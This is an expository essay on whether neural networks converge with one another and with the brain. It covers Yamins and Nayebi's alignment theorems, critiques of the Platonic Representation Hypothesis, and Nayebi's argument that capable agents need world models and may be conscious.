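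More generally, each ReLU unit puts a bend in the network's response wherever the unit's sum crosses zero. A linear map that keeps all the information cannot remove or move a bend. If two networks have weak alignment both before and after the activation function, their bends must therefore be in the same places. Two units that bend in the same place have sums that are multiples of each other, so they match. Yamins and Nayebi prove a similar result for softplus, the smooth activation function in Thobani and colleagues' simulation, by matching curves instead of bends.

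The result covers only used axes. A ReLU unit's axis is used if the task's inputs fall on both sides of its bend, the next layer gives the unit some weight, and no other unit duplicates the bend. Let m be the smallest number of used axes with which a network of the given design can perform the task to a chosen standard, and let d be the number of units in the layer. If a network meets that standard, then:

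Aligned fraction ≥ m/d

If a task requires 600 axes in a layer of 768 units, at least 78% of the units must have a match. In a layer of 3,072 units, the same 600 axes would guarantee a match for only about 20%. The figure of 600 is invented, because Yamins and Nayebi have not measured the number of required axes in a real network. They suggest estimating it by narrowing layers or removing units until performance falls. They expect it to be a fair share of the number of units in a layer, since larger models keep improving, which suggests that the added units contribute to performance.

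### How alignment passes upstream

The m/d bound assumes weak alignment in two neighboring layers. A further theorem starts from weak alignment in the last layer alone and works backward. Each sum in that layer is a weighted total of the activity one layer below. Once the linear map has put both networks in the same coordinates, they offer two formulas for the same quantity:

b + Σ vⱼ φ(gⱼ(x)) = b′ + Σ v′ᵢ φ(g′ᵢ(x))

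Here φ is the activation function, the g's are the sums computed one layer down, the v's are the weights on them, and the b's are constants. Every bend on the left must also appear on the right. If each unit produces its own bend, the units one layer down must match. Those layers are then strongly aligned, and therefore also weakly aligned, so the same argument applies to the layer below, and so on toward the input. Yamins and Nayebi offer this argument to explain the "zippering" that Thobani and colleagues observed.

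The argument fails if some units have no net effect on the output. Suppose a layer contains two copies of a unit, and the next layer gives them weights of 1 and −1. Their effects cancel, so the other network can produce the same output without containing anything like them. The theorem therefore applies only to minimal networks, in which no unit is redundant and each affects the output in a way that no other unit in its layer does.

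Even some minimal networks are exceptions. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, which Yamins and Nayebi used to work on the proofs, found one after several hours. In this example, two small networks compute the same output using different units in the middle, but only if three of the 15 parameters equal exactly −1, 0 and 0. The authors prove that, under some further technical conditions, weights drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of producing such an exception.

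Real networks agree only approximately, so the authors also derive a bound that allows for error:

Aligned fraction ≥ 1 − e² ∏L² / ((1 − θ)² d)

In this formula, e is the mismatch in the last layer, and θ is how closely two units must agree to count as aligned, where 1 means perfect agreement. L limits how much the mismatch can grow in one step back, and ∏L² is the product of the squares of these limits over all the steps. The formula as written is for ReLU, and it holds only if e is small enough.

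With the illustrative values e = 1, L = 2 at every step, d = 100 and θ = 0.5, the bound one step back is 1 − 4/25, which guarantees that at least 84% of units align. Two steps back, it guarantees 36%. Three steps back, the bound is 1 − 64/25, or −1.56, so the units might still align, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. To guarantee 84% three steps back, the mismatch in the last layer would have to be 1/4 as large, and for ten steps back, 1/512 as large. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated L for real networks, so nobody knows how far back the guarantee reaches in practice.

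### Transformers

For each piece of its input, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each block reads from this stream and adds its results back. Within a block, attention heads combine information from different pieces of the input, and a small network called an MLP then processes each piece separately.

Yamins and Nayebi find that strong alignment can hold for the hidden units of the MLPs and, under additional assumptions, for the attention heads. Two heads match if they attend to the same places and produce the same output, even if their internal numbers differ. One assumption is that each head has a single counterpart in the other network that reproduces its behavior, rather than several that reproduce it jointly.

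In the residual stream, by contrast, individual coordinates are arbitrary. One could mix them all together and adjust every part of the network that reads from or writes to the stream, and the network's behavior would be unchanged. We can therefore expect only weak alignment there.

This may explain a result that seemed to be evidence against privileged axes. In 2025 Chaitanya Kapoor, Sudhanshu Srivastava and Khosla found that vision transformers matched one another well, layer by layer, under linear measures, but found little sign that individual units matched. Yamins and Nayebi reply that the comparison used the residual stream, where their theory predicts no such match. This explanation came after the result, so it is not yet evidence for the theory. But it does predict that the same comparison should find matches between individual hidden units in the MLPs.

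### Whether the choice of measure still matters

If weak alignment implies strong alignment, a lenient measure and a strict one should lead to the same conclusion. Yamins and Nayebi therefore call the search for the right measure "a bit moot." They make an exception for representational similarity analysis, which gives a feature more influence if many units carry it. Two networks with the same axes can thus get a low score if one has more copies of some axes. They propose correcting for these copies before comparing the networks.

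This conclusion is premature for comparisons with brains. The theorems apply when two systems are very nearly aligned, but models still leave much of the variance in inferior temporal (IT) cortex unexplained. When alignment is this incomplete, measures can disagree, as they did when Thobani and colleagues compared topographic networks with ordinary ones.

### Is convergence "probably inevitable"?

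Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is "probably inevitable" under certain conditions, but it is uncertain whether brains meet them.

One condition is that the solutions are minimal. The authors speculate that evolution favors minimal brains because spare neurons waste energy. But neurons are noisy and can die, so having several that do the same job also has advantages. Artificial networks may not be minimal either. Thobani and colleagues got low scores when they predicted some models from brain activity, possibly because those models have features that the brain lacks. If so, those models and the brain are not minimal solutions to the same task.

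The exceptions have zero probability only if the weights are random, and training does not set weights at random. A point placed at random in a square has zero probability of landing exactly on the diagonal, but a process that makes its two coordinates equal will always put it there. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should favor the exceptions, but they leave the question open. Even if a network only comes close to an exception, L can be very large, which makes the approximate bound very weak.

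The most serious doubt is whether the brain and the network share a task. The backward argument works only if their last layers agree closely, and good performance does not ensure this. People and networks both name most objects correctly but make different mistakes. Cao and Yamins accept that training tasks are only stand-ins for what the visual system evolved to do, and they expect solutions to differ where the tasks do.

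The plateau in brain prediction suggests that this difference matters. If sorting ImageNet photographs were the brain's own task, networks that got better at it should have kept matching IT more closely. But self-supervised networks, which learn from a different objective, match IT about as well as networks trained with labels. Perhaps both kinds of training require some of the same abilities as natural vision. The theorems cannot confirm this, because they assume two systems whose outputs already agree.

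## From similar representations to a shared reality and to sentience

The alignment theorems concern two networks that perform the same task. Some researchers argue more broadly that networks trained for different purposes, such as recognizing photographs and predicting text, come to represent the world in the same way, or that machines able to do what people do may also come to have experiences. Both claims draw on Yamins's work, but studies that predict brain activity cannot by themselves establish either one.

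### Different tasks in one world

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh, Phillip Isola and two colleagues at MIT propose that as networks grow and train on more data and tasks, they converge on one statistical model of reality, meaning a model of which events tend to occur together. Pictures and sentences record the same events in different ways, so a network that learns enough from either should arrive at the same model. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall.

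To compare two networks, the team checked whether they treat the same items as similar. Let A(i) be the k items whose representations in one network lie closest to that of item i, and let B(i) be the same for the other network. The score is the average overlap:

Score = average over all i of |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

A score of 1 means that every item has the same neighbors in both networks. The measure can compare a network that processes only images with one that processes only text, as long as each image has a matching caption.

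Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another, while weaker models varied more. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its nearest neighbors for each item matched those of the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, which means the two models shared, on average, between one and two of each item's ten nearest neighbors. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with much left to explain.

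Isola says in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that half the field finds the hypothesis obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong. Alexei Efros, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects in the same article that Wikipedia pictures and captions contain similar information by design, whereas much of what we see is hard to put into words. In one of the team's experiments, more detailed captions raised the agreement, which fits this objection. The team also accepts that networks cannot converge if their data contain different information; for example, no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech." They add that networks built for one narrow purpose may not converge, and that researchers' preference for humanlike systems may account for some of the similarity.

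Their mathematical argument assumes an idealized world in which every event produces exactly one image and one caption. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data and a good enough fit, such a network gives observations a and b this similarity:

Similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If dogs and leashes occur together far more often than they would by chance, they get a high similarity. In the idealized world, the probabilities are the same for images and captions, so both networks learn the same similarities. To test this on real data, the team calculated similarities between colors from how often the colors occur together in images. The results resembled both human color perception and the color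 similarities that language models learn from text.

The hypothesis draws considerably on Yamins's work. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* cites the 2014 study as evidence that networks align with brains as well as with one another. It also equates one of its explanations for convergence with the contravariance principle. In lecture slides from February, *Using Embodied Agents to Reverse-Engineer Natural Intelligence*, Nayebi (2026) likewise calls the hypothesis "the AI version of Contravariance."

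But the contravariance principle alone cannot explain why vision and language models agree. Even if only a few representations work for recognizing photographs and only a few work for predicting text, the two sets need not overlap. The hypothesis must also assume that the solutions converge because both tasks reflect the same world.

By August 2026 Yamins and Nayebi had distinguished contravariance from the Platonic hypothesis. They write that contravariance implies very high alignment between solutions to the same task, while the Platonic hypothesis concerns the minimum alignment to expect between solutions to different tasks in the same world. They find this minimum surprisingly high, though much lower than the minimum for a shared task, and they regard the support for it as mostly empirical so far.

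### Correcting the similarity scores

Some of the reported convergence comes from how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger networks get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common.

Wide layers can inflate similarity scores. Many studies use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one network with those in another. For two unrelated networks, the expected CKA score is above zero and grows with d/n, where d is the number of units in a layer and n is the number of items. Some layers in the vision-language comparison had eight times as many units as there were items. The nearest-neighbor score has a chance level of k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbors, so it doesn't depend on width. With ten neighbors and 1,024 items,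 chance is about 0.01, and a score of 0.16 is well above it.

Depth also inflates similarity scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. The best of 2,304 chance scores will tend to be higher than the best of 144.

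Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures. They repeat the whole comparison many times on shuffled data, including the search for the best pair of layers, and find a threshold τ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is:

Calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

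If the raw score s is 0.40 and τ is 0.25, for instance, the calibrated score is 0.20.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, CKA scores correlated with the language model's ability at 0.86. After calibration, the correlation fell to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in the scores with model size. The correlation for the nearest-neighbor score stayed near 0.85. Huh and colleagues used the nearest-neighbor score for their main vision-language result, so calibration doesn't overturn that result. In a further test, the networks matched on which items are neighbors but not on how far apart those neighbors are.

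Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighborhoods. They say it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic one, since networks with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighborhoods. But the correction counts against the idealized argument about events that occur together. If two networks learned the same similarities up to a constant, their distances would also match, and the distances in these networks don't. No one has yet explained why only the neighborhoods converge.

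### Whether agreement reveals reality

If networks are approaching a model of reality and the brain has one too, more capable networks should match the brain better. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, checked this prediction against 25 functional MRI studies. Several found that larger language models predicted brain activity better. But when Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain nearly as well as models trained on billions.

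López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the Platonic hypothesis. The evidence does suggest that brains and language models share some structure, but the results on scale are too mixed to show steady convergence. Resemblance between brains and models is also a weak test of the hypothesis, because a network and a brain could resemble each other without either having an accurate model of the world.

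Systems with similar representations might share a human point of view. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that text, images, sound and brain recordings have a common structure, but they reject the Platonic explanation that this structure reflects a shared reality. People take the photographs, write the captions and lie in the scanners, in environments on Earth, so the common structure may reflect human brains and surroundings. It may also come from the methods that turn data into lists of numbers. Adding more human data of the same kind cannot rule out these explanations.

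It can also be unclear what a representation is about. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) draw on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs when a network processes a picture of a dog, and sometimes a picture of a horse in poor light. The pattern might represent dogs, with the horse as an error, or it might represent anything that looks a certain way. Its correlation with the pictures fits both readings. Finding the same pattern in a second network doesn't settle which is right, because both readings apply there too.

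Many philosophers hold that what an internal pattern represents depends on its function, meaning what the rest of the system uses it to do. Some tie function to evolution, which would exclude artificial networks, but Nicholas Shea thinks learning can also supply it. Landau and Keren therefore don't deny that networks can represent things. They want researchers to find out which internal states a network relies on and how those states contribute to its successes and errors. Their objection applies to the claim that networks are discovering the structure of reality, not to the more modest claim that they learn similar statistical patterns.

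### What Yamins has said about brains and minds

Similar representations do not guarantee similar cognition. Two systems can respond alike to photographs and still learn, reason and make mistakes differently. A further question is whether a system has experience, meaning that it feels like something to be that system.

In *A Fruitful Reciprocity*, a talk at MIT, Yamins (2023) called the models of 2016 "obviously deeply wrong" as accounts of the brain. They depended on labels and lacked feedback connections and the brain's spatial layout. He thought later work had made the models harder to reject, though not yet good.

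He also described a test of cognition in which people and models saw the beginning of a physical scene and judged whether a red object would hit a yellow one. Vision models did far worse than people. Models did much better if they received a description of the objects as connected particles, but Yamins called this "cheating," since a person has to work out the objects from the image. The results show that models from the family that best predicted the visual cortex could still lack an ordinary human ability. They cover only the vision models of 2023, and later ones could do better.

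In *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, a 2025 episode of a Stanford podcast, Nicholas Weiler suggested to Yamins that brains and networks might perform similar computations. Yamins replied that researchers disagree about what that would mean, and said, "I shy away from that statement." He was willing to say that good AI models are the most accurate quantitative models of the brain, and that there are probably few ways to do what brains do.

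Yamins asked how anyone knows that language models are not like the brain, given how well they predict activity in its language areas. But he also said that evolution and social life shaped the brain, whereas language models learn by predicting text and train on roughly 10,000 times more of it than a person sees in a lifetime. He was just as cautious about his proposed "digital brain," a network trained directly on brain recordings. He told Weiler that it would have no personality and would not match people at making complex decisions about their lives.

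Neither the talk nor the podcast deals with sentience. Nayebi, Yamins's former doctoral student, writes in the 2026 blog post *What Capable Agents Must Know* that Yamins suggested capable robots may inevitably become sentient and recommended the *Star Trek* episode "The Measure of a Man." The post does not give Yamins's reasons, and the argument that follows is Nayebi's.

### What a capable agent must contain

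Engineers have long known that an agent can act optimally by keeping a model of its environment. That does not prove that it has to. Nayebi (2026), in the technical paper *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asks what an agent must contain if it performs well on average across a family of tests. The measure of performance is regret:

Regret = 1 − V/V*

Here V is the agent's probability of success and V* is the highest probability any agent could achieve.

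In the basic test, the agent bets on whether an action will have a certain result "at most k times" or "more than k times" in n attempts, then makes the attempts. Suppose one bet would win 80% of the time and the other 20%. An agent that chooses the worse bet with probability w succeeds with probability 0.8 − 0.6w, so its regret is 0.75w. If its regret is 0.075, it chooses the worse bet only 10% of the time. An agent with low regret must therefore usually choose the better bet, at least when the odds are clearly uneven.

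The bets also show what the agent expects. Suppose an action produces the result 30% of the time and the agent will make 100 attempts. A good agent bets on "more than k" for every k from 0 to 29, then switches to "at most k." Nayebi's formula takes the 30 bets made before the switch, subtracts one half and divides by 100, which gives 0.295, close to the true 0.30. Nayebi proves that the average error of these estimates has an upper bound that shrinks as the number of attempts grows and regret falls. The agent's choices thus contain a model of what its actions do. If the tests involve only one attempt, the agent can do well without an accurate model.

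Other tests require other kinds of structure. If two situations look identical but call for different bets because of what happened earlier, the agent needs memory. For instance, someone who has seen keys go into one of two identical drawers has to remember which one. If the agent must handle several kinds of conditions, it needs a lasting internal state that tracks which kind it currently faces. Nayebi compares such states to the basic functions of emotion, such as alertness.

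The last result, on convergence, is that if two agents have almost no regret on the same tests and make no internal distinctions that the tests do not require, each agent's representation can be converted into the other's without losing information. This is a loose kind of similarity, since a message and its encrypted copy also contain the same information but look nothing alike. The later theorems by Yamins and Nayebi give a closer match, but only under further conditions.

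All these results depend on what the tests require. As Nayebi points out, no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between states when its goals don't depend on the difference. The convergence result would apply to a robot and a person only if both performed nearly as well as possible on the same tasks, and people often fall well short of that.

### The step to experience

The blog post argues in two steps that capability leads to world models, memory, emotion-like states and convergence, and that these lead to first-person experience. Nayebi stresses that the second step is unproven and calls it a major open question, but he considers it reasonable and believes that robust agency "implies consciousness."

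Nayebi's main reason is that an agent must model itself to predict the effects of its actions. The post also cites studies that found emotion-like internal states and some introspective awareness in language models, but acknowledges that it is unclear whether the models feel anything. These findings bear mostly on the first step. A delivery robot that drives differently on ice needs an internal state that tracks whether the road is icy, and a model of its own brakes. Both help explain its driving, but neither shows whether it feels cautious.

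The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell objected that consciousness may depend on how such parts are connected. Nayebi thinks this is possible but unlikely, because a good world model already includes a self-model and because human brains are conscious despite differences in their wiring. But human brains also share an ancestry, a general layout and the same kinds of cells. Their differences show that consciousness survives some changes in wiring, but not that it would survive in a computer chip. The theorems cannot show this either, because they concern the information an agent must keep and specify little about its wiring.

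A commenter on the post made a more basic objection, that the results are about computation, not consciousness. Nayebi replied that consciousness must be a computation because brains produce it through physical processes, and all finite physical processes are computations. The commenter answered that whether a physical process counts as a computation depends on how an observer interprets it, which Nayebi denies.

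Even if Nayebi is right about this, the second step does not follow. If consciousness is a computation, some computations produce it, but they need not be the ones that capable agents must perform. Nayebi accepts that it is still unknown which computations are necessary and sufficient for consciousness. The theorems cannot settle this, because they derive an agent's internal structure from its success at tests, and none of those tests measures experience.
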